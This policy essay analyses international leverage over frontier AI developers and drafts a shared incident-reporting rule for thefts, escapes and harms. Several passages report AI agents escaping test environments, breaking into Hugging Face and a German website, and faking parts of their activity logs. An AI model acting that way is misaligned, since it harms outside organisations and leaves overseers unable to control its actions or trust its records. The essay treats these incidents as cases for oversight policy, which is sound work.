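A coalition that cannot influence a developer through its customers might try to do so through its suppliers. Frontier AI needs advanced chips, whose production depends on a few companies, many of them in countries that do not lead in AI.

| Input | Where the main suppliers are | How concentrated supply is |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the smallest circuits | Netherlands (ASML) | One supplier |
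| Mirrors and high-power lasers for those machines | Germany (Zeiss and Trumpf) | One main supplier of each |
| Advanced photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings for chips | Japan | Roughly 90% from Japanese companies |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | South Korea (SK Hynix and Samsung) | Most of the world's supply |
| Manufacturing of the most advanced processors | Taiwan (TSMC) | Most of the world's supply |

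In theory, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan could refuse to supply chip factories that served developers outside a safety agreement. Withholding new EUV machines would take effect slowly, because factories could keep running the ones they already have. Withholding spare parts and ASML's engineers would disrupt production sooner. Both measures would first hurt the main buyers, chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea, rather than the AI developers in California they were meant to influence.

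The United States could retaliate through the same supply chain. The Dutch company ASML makes the light source for its EUV machines in San Diego, chip designers around the world use American software, and Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips. US export rules can also cover equipment made abroad if it depends on American technology. If the Dutch government tried to cut off American developers, ASML could become unable to build its EUV machines.

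#### Pax Silica

Such a move is even less likely because most of these suppliers' governments have joined Pax Silica, the US-led group on technology supply chains. The US launched it in December 2025 with Japan and South Korea among the first members. It had 24 signatories after a summit in June 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues, and the newcomers included the EU, Germany and the Netherlands. Taiwan has endorsed its principles in a separate statement.

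The group's declaration is non-binding and does not forbid members to restrict exports to the United States. But members joined to secure their own supplies and investment, and restricting exports would put both at risk. At the June summit, the United States and 34 other countries also backed a "pro-growth" approach to AI in a joint statement. Chatham House calls the group a "coalition of capabilities", held together by economic exchange rather than shared principles.

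One of its projects could still be useful for a safety rule. The State Department is funding a system to certify where chips and AI equipment come from and to speed up their shipment, beginning with Panama's ports and customs. A coalition could use similar records to locate large clusters of chips. For now, though, the US government decides what the project is for.

The same countries have already used their position against China, with American encouragement. The Netherlands has never let ASML sell an EUV machine to China, and in 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments added export controls on other chipmaking tools. These controls were meant to limit what China could build. Nobody has offered to lift them if Chinese developers meet a safety standard, so they give Beijing no reason to adopt one. By contrast, any country could free itself from the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions by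 meeting the protocol's limits on chemicals.

### Pressure on the rule-makers

States outside the treaty can apply pressure too. In February 2025, Trump ordered his officials to consider tariffs against countries whose digital taxes or regulations harmed American companies. In August he threatened such countries with large additional tariffs and limits on exports of American chips.

Canada had already given way, dropping its tax on large digital companies on 29 June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. The EU has been firmer and went ahead with its fine against X that December. Within weeks, the US trade office threatened restrictions on European service companies, and the State Department imposed an entry ban on Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the platform law.

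The EU exported about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. If the US responded to an AI fine with an extra 10% tariff on those goods, the tariff would cost about €53 billion a year at the same level of trade, almost 90 times the €600 million fine in the earlier example. American importers and customers would pay part of that, which gives the US government a reason to hesitate. But a European government deciding whether to support a fine also has to consider the harm to its carmakers and drug companies.

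A coalition could agree in advance to respond jointly to tariffs. It could also leave individual cases to an independent enforcer, so that no single minister could drop one as part of a deal. The EU's AI Office is not independent in this sense, since it is part of the European Commission, which also negotiates the EU's trade deals.

#### Late releases in Europe

Companies can put pressure on the EU by withholding products from its market. Several AI products reached Europe late, and at least one was closed to European companies.

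| Product | First release | Release in the EU | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months |
| Anthropic's Claude chatbot | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | 2 months |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 vision models | September 2024 | Licence excluded people and companies based in the EU | – |

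The AI Act explains few of these delays, because its duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025. Ireland's data protection regulator had asked Google for more information before Bard's release, and Apple blamed an EU competition law for its delay. The table is better evidence that developers can treat Europe as a separate market, which weakens the Brussels effect. It also shows that they usually release their products there eventually, since four of the five arrived within a year.

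European customers may also lose access to a model because of decisions in Washington, as the US government's hold on Fable 5 showed. This weakens the argument that Europe could secure its access to AI simply by regulating less.

#### The delay to the high-risk rules

The EU has also delayed some of its own rules. Its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that they will now start on 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk systems inside regulated products on 2 August 2028. The Commission said the main reason was that technical standards were not ready. Chatham House thinks industry pressure, worries about growth and fear of an American backlash also contributed to the EU's wider retreat from safety.

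The delay did not affect the duties for frontier models, and the same package of amendments banned AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent. The EU has therefore made concessions mainly on rules that apply to many ordinary businesses, including European ones. How it handles OpenAI and Anthropic will be better evidence of whether it can withstand American pressure over frontier AI.

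### Models that never go on sale

A rule tied to sales is hard to apply to a model while its developer uses it only internally. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. He also cites an estimate by METR, an AI evaluation group, that developers' best internal models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. That lead can matter if a developer is using the model to help build its successor.

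Some EU duties begin before release, at least for a model that the developer plans to sell in Europe. The Commission's guidelines say that a model's life starts with its main training run, and the developer must assess and reduce systemic risks from then on. The developer should estimate how much computation training will require before it starts. If the total will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, it must notify the Commission within two weeks. The Commission could therefore learn about an American model months before anyone in Europe can use it.

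The guidelines do not bind companies, however, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. They also offer little help with a model that the developer never intends to sell in Europe. The Act's explanatory text seems ambiguous about whether the Act covers such models. Recital 97 exempts models used for purely internal processes, under certain conditions, but adds that models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations". It also excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market.

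Pistillo considers it an open question whether the Act covers internal use, but he finds one argument for coverage especially persuasive. Under Recital 97, a model counts as being on the market once its developer has built it into a system and put that system into service. Developers usually build an internal model into a larger system, with access to tools and company data, before using it. The Act could also apply if employees in the EU use the system or receive its results.

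That argument has a geographical weakness, because the Act defines putting a system into service in terms of its use in the EU. A company that kept an internal system and its results within the United States could argue that it had not used the system in the EU. A developer worried about the Act could, for example, deny its Paris office access to the system.

The OpenAI and Anthropic cases may bring the first official answer. The harm reached outside organisations, but the agents escaped during testing, so Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) discusses whether the Act covers models that break out of a test environment. Lawyers told reporters that the research exemption excludes testing from the Act. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the preparations think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.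 The companies' replies may matter because the Commission asked whether the agents had affected any organisations based in the EU.

EU legislators could remove some of the doubt by requiring any developer that sells a frontier model in Europe to report on its unreleased models as well. But inspectors could not check those reports without access to the developer's most closely guarded systems, and the US government could forbid that access.

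Even that rule would not reach a developer that sold nothing in the EU. The coalition could try to ban products, such as drugs or computer chips, that an unreleased model had helped to design. But customs officers cannot tell from a finished product how it was made, which is the problem that defeated the Montreal Protocol's parties with circuit boards.

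## Worked example: a shared incident-reporting rule for frontier AI

Governments can require a developer to tell them when something goes wrong with an unreleased model, even if inspectors never get to examine it. Suppose the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and South Korea agree on such a rule while the United States and China stay outside. A developer must report a serious incident to one of the five authorities, which then warns the other four.

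Reporting is a promising subject for a rule without the two leading developer states because it doesn't slow developers down. A developer that reports the theft of a model keeps its lead, so it has little reason to move its work elsewhere. It may still want to hide an embarrassing incident, so the rule needs penalties. Governments also have a use for the information. Singer and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a study of California's law, expect many of them to want a report when a model causes serious harm within their borders.

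### What companies already have to report

California and New York define a reportable incident in the same words. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* list four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone accesses, alters or copies a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
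2. A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The laws define such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

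The EU's Code of Practice turns the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents without undue delay into fixed deadlines. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure after it learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was the cause. The limit for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The theft of a model's weights counts as such a breach even if nobody is hurt.

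China's rules cover computer networks in general. They require every network operator in the country, including foreign companies, to report incidents that are at least "relatively major", such as a leak of more than a million people's personal information (Morgan Lewis, *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework*, 2025). The deadlines are in hours (Mayer Brown, *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect*, 2025).

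| | EU Code of Practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | China, incident measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Applies from** | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 November 2025 |
| **What counts** | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches | The four kinds listed above | The same four kinds | Cybersecurity incidents that are "relatively major" or worse |
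| **Who reports** | Signatories whose models have systemic risk | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | The same, if the model has a link to New York | Network operators in China |
| **To whom** | EU AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The sector's regulator and the police for critical infrastructure; the provincial cyberspace office for others |
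| **Deadline** | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for others |
| **Confidentiality** | Officials must protect trade secrets | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt from public records requests | Officials must protect trade secrets |
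| **Penalty** | Under the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | Severe if a late or false report causes serious harm; leniency for prompt reporting |

The American fines are small. A $1 million fine is 0.005% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion a year. In both states, only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue can be fined for failing to report, although smaller frontier developers must also report. China's mix of punishment and leniency, described in Bird & Bird's *New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures in China*, gives companies a clearer reason to report early.

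#### The Hugging Face attack

The first hard case for California's definition came in summer 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the state's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had already explained why the attack might not have to be reported. Nobody was hurt and the damage was limited, which ruled out three of the four kinds of incident. The fourth requires deception, which was arguable because the agents may simply have used every available means to solve their task. It also requires the attack to demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which was even harder to show.

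Outside investigators later found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which strengthens the case that the agents were deceptive. But a developer has to decide whether to report long before outsiders publish their findings. If the duty to report depends on the results of an investigation, developers will usually report too late, if they report at all.

OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily, then asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). But companies don't always disclose incidents. Mission Local mentions a Reuters report that tied OpenAI to an earlier incident in May, when agents hijacked a German website. The company had not disclosed that incident, and SB 53 did not cover it.

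### A stolen model and a hospital

Suppose a criminal group copies the weights of a frontier model in March 2027. The developer, a large Californian company, sells the model in New York and the EU and has signed the EU Code. It notices the theft the next day. On day 6 the group uses the model to break into an Osaka hospital's computers, and a patient dies after doctors have to postpone an operation. On day 8 the developer realises that the attackers used its model.

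| Day | What happens | Whom the developer must tell |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The group copies the weights | Nobody, because the developer doesn't know yet |
| 1 | The developer notices the theft | Nobody yet, but the EU's five days begin |
| 6 | The group attacks the hospital | The EU AI Office, about the theft |
| 8 | The developer links the attack to its model | Nobody yet, but the clocks start in New York and California |
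| 9 | The hospital is still in trouble | A suitable authority, such as the police, if lives are in imminent danger |
| 10 | – | The EU AI Office again, if the attack counts as a serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| 11 | – | New York's AI office |
| 23 | – | California's Office of Emergency Services |

None of these rules requires anyone to warn Japan. The hospital would report the attack to Japanese authorities, but it wouldn't know that the attackers had a stolen frontier model. The EU AI Office would know about the theft by the end of day 6. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the EU share confidential information with countries that have signed a confidentiality agreement, but does not require it to.

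The American offices are no better placed to help. California's law lists only American bodies as permitted recipients of a report. New York's office can pass reports to "other governmental entities", which could include foreign ones, but a state financial regulator may hesitate to contact officials in Tokyo. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes sharing reports among US states through an existing financial-regulatory platform, but this would still leave out other countries.

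If the patient had survived unharmed, neither state would have received a report. The theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, and damage to one hospital is far below the $1 billion threshold. The 24-hour duty wouldn't apply either, because it covers only critical safety incidents.

China's rules would not apply to this developer if it ran no network in China. If the hospital were in Shanghai, it would have to report a sufficiently serious attack within one hour if it counted as critical infrastructure, or within four hours if it did not. Chinese officials would then learn about the attack faster than anyone in the table, but not about the stolen model behind it. A Chinese developer whose weights were stolen would have its own duty to report as a network operator, though it is less clear how a theft that exposed no personal data would rank on China's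 severity scale.

This assumes that the developer notices the theft quickly. If it noticed on day 10, it would not have to tell the EU until day 15. A developer can also be slow to recognise that its own model caused an incident. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests. The victim's report is therefore as useful as the developer's, and somebody has to match the two.

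### Drafting the common rule

The coalition could use the twin-rule method from driverless vehicles, with one technical annex and two legal versions around it.

#### The technical annex

1. The rule covers any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including one that only its developer uses.
2. A developer must report if it has good reason to believe that:
   - someone has accessed, altered or copied a model's weights without permission;
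   - a model has entered an outside computer system without permission, or has escaped its developer's control;
   - a model has deceived its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this; or
   - a model has contributed to a death, a serious injury, major damage to property or the disruption of an essential service.
3. The developer sends a short notice within 24 hours if someone has taken the weights or lives are in danger, and within 72 hours in other cases.
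4. The notice gives the date, the model version, the kind of incident, whether it is continuing, who may be at risk, whether it involved internal use, and a contact who can answer questions at any hour.
5. A full report follows within 15 days, with monthly updates until the developer has resolved the incident.
6. Every three months, the developer summarises incidents and near misses involving its internal models, or states that there were none.
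7. A report is not an admission of fault. Authorities protect trade secrets and dangerous technical details.

The computing threshold matches those in California, New York and South Korea. The EU could keep its lower threshold of 10²⁵ for reports to its own AI Office. For its reporting form, the coalition could start from the Commission's November 2025 template, described in Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

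The annex drops the requirement that a theft or escape must hurt someone before it must be reported. It also lets a developer send a few facts early and the rest later, as Arnold and Llerena recommend when a full report would delay fixing the problem. They think incidents like the Hugging Face attack could have a more relaxed deadline. I think 72 hours is better, because an outside victim may still be fighting an intruder it can't identify.

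Both American states already ask large developers to regularly summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a duty can reward a company for assessing less, because one with no assessment has nothing to summarise. The annex's sixth paragraph avoids this by requiring an answer even when there were no incidents.

A broad definition will produce some trivial reports. For example, an agent that logs into a website with an old password has technically entered an outside system without permission. The Code of Practice has a similar weakness. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* says the Code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents. The annex should therefore include worked examples of incidents that must be reported and incidents that need not be.

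#### The binding version

Inside the coalition, the annex would be part of an agreement with six further duties:

1. Each member names one authority and gives it the power to demand information and impose fines. If a member misses the deadline for this, developers report to another member's authority until it catches up.
2. A developer that offers any frontier model in a member's market must report incidents involving all its frontier models, wherever they happen.
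3. A report to one authority counts as a report to all five.
4. That authority warns the other four within 24 hours. It may leave out trade secrets, but must describe the danger and what possible victims can do.
5. Hospitals, power companies and other essential services report serious cyberattacks to the same authority, which checks them against developers' notices.
6. Changes to the annex take effect after six months for every member that does not object.

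The agreement could enter into force once the EU and two other members had ratified it. The EU and South Korea have frontier AI laws to build on, while Britain, Japan and Canada would probably need new legislation to compel developers to report. The EU would also have to settle whether its AI Act covers models that developers use only internally.

New York's law has two useful provisions: large developers must name three contacts and share the cost of running the office that oversees them. But a new authority can be slow to get started. New York's office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), just over three months before the law takes effect.

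Sharing details with five governments makes leaks more likely. A warning should therefore include only what happened, for example that someone has stolen a model with strong hacking skills, and not how the thieves got in. The first authority can keep the full report and answer specific questions.

#### The version for outsiders

The other version is a short model law containing the same annex. A government that adopts it chooses its own authority and penalties. It doesn't have to share reports with the coalition, but it can send warnings when it wishes.

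In the United States, a federal agency could publish the annex as voluntary guidance. California and New York could then designate it under the equivalence clauses in their laws, since it is at least as strict as the state rules. The annex would have legal force in both states for any developer that chose to follow it, without a treaty or an act of Congress. In New York, the developer would also have to send the state a copy of each report.

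This depends on a federal agency publishing the guidance, which is doubtful under an administration that opposes robust regulation. But California's legislature could copy the annex's definition into SB 53 without the federal guidance, and OpenAI's request for a stronger law suggests that at least one large developer might not oppose the change.

China would have less to change because its deadlines are already shorter than the annex's. It could add the theft of model weights and the escape of an AI system to its list of serious incidents. Whether it then told anyone abroad would depend on its new channel with the United States or on a separate decision to warn the coalition.

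### Choosing the right instrument for each step

| Step | Instrument | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Defining an incident and designing the form | Soft standard | Outsiders can copy it without accepting any outside authority |
| Filing a report | Mutual recognition among members | All five use the same annex, and receiving a notice requires little judgement |
| Warning other members | Binding duty | An authority may be tempted to protect a local company |
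| Accepting reports made under an outsider's law | Equivalence finding | The coalition can decide alone and withdraw the finding later |
| Deciding fault and penalties | None; each member decides for itself | Members' laws differ, and a shared decision would delay warnings |

Mutual recognition is much easier for incident reports than for safety tests. If the Canadian authority receives a notice that someone has stolen a model, its British counterpart only has to trust Canada to pass the notice on, and doesn't have to rely on Canada's opinion of the model's safety.

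An equivalence finding would let an American developer file only with its home authority, provided that authority forwarded the report to the coalition. None of the current outsiders has a law that would qualify. New York's 72-hour deadline is short enough for most cases, but its law requires developers to report a theft only after someone has been hurt. California has the same gap and a much longer deadline. China's rules set short deadlines but include no arrangement for passing reports to the coalition. The coalition should publish these reasons so that each government knows what it would have to change.

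#### The hospital again

The developer notices the theft on day 1. Under the draft rule, it must notify the EU AI Office by day 2, and the AI Office must warn Japan by day 3. Japanese officials then have three days to tell hospitals to install urgent software updates, check their backups and watch for unusual activity. When the attack comes on day 6, the hospital reports it to an authority that already knows about the stolen model and can ask the developer for help that day.

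Three days may not be enough to save this hospital. A warning that names no target is easy to ignore, and many hospitals run old software they can't update quickly. But the thieves are unlikely to stop at one victim, and the second or third hospital would have more time and better information.

### Signs that the rule is failing

Suppose the rule takes effect on 1 January 2028. The coalition should decide before then what would count as failure, because members will find excuses more easily once their own companies are involved. The limits in this table are judgement calls.

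| Problem | What would reveal it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| An unused channel | An authority misses two weekly test messages in a row, or receives a notice and sends no warning | 31 January 2028 |
| Late reports | Two or more developers miss a deadline, judged by their own records of when they learned about the incident | 30 April 2028 |
| Differing definitions | The five authorities classify the same 20 invented incidents and disagree about more than four | 30 June 2028 |
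| Silence about internal models | All summaries for the first year report no incidents, while victims, employees or journalists reveal some | 31 January 2029 |

A lack of reports is the hardest result to interpret, because the authority can't tell whether developers are operating safely or concealing incidents. To find out, it could compare developers' reports with those from victims, protect employees who come forward, and inspect the records of one randomly chosen developer each quarter.

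The coalition will have some evidence before 2028. California must produce an annual report with anonymised information about incidents from January 2027, and New York must do the same a year later. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed in 2026 that their models had got into other organisations' systems without permission. If California's first report lists no incidents, the coalition will have good reason not to copy the state's definition of an incident. But an empty report could also mean that companies had ignored the law, since a California legislator told the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

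New York's enforcement will provide another comparison. The state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). If the unit can get timely reports with fines of $1 million to $3 million, the coalition may not need much larger fines.

### If neither outsider ever joins

The rule would still cover most of the leading American developers, because they sell in the EU, as well as any Chinese developers that offer their models there. These developers would have to report thefts and escapes that no American state now requires them to report, including those involving internal models. If a developer reported an incident to only one of the five members, the other four would hear about it too.

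The coalition would learn nothing from a developer that sold only in the United States or China, or from a government that built its own models. The US government could also forbid a company to report a theft to foreign authorities on national security grounds. The company would then have to choose between breaking American law and risking its European sales, and would almost certainly obey the US government. The rule also could not recover stolen weights, and it would lead developers to guard them better only if they feared having to report a theft.

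The coalition should send its warnings to the United States and China anyway. A group that attacks a hospital in Osaka can also attack one in Ohio or Chengdu. A general warning takes almost no effort to share, and the coalition would lose nothing if neither government replied. It could leave out anything that would help a foreign intelligence service.

The rule can also be useful with fewer than five members. The EU and Japan alone could give the hospital in Osaka the same three days' warning.
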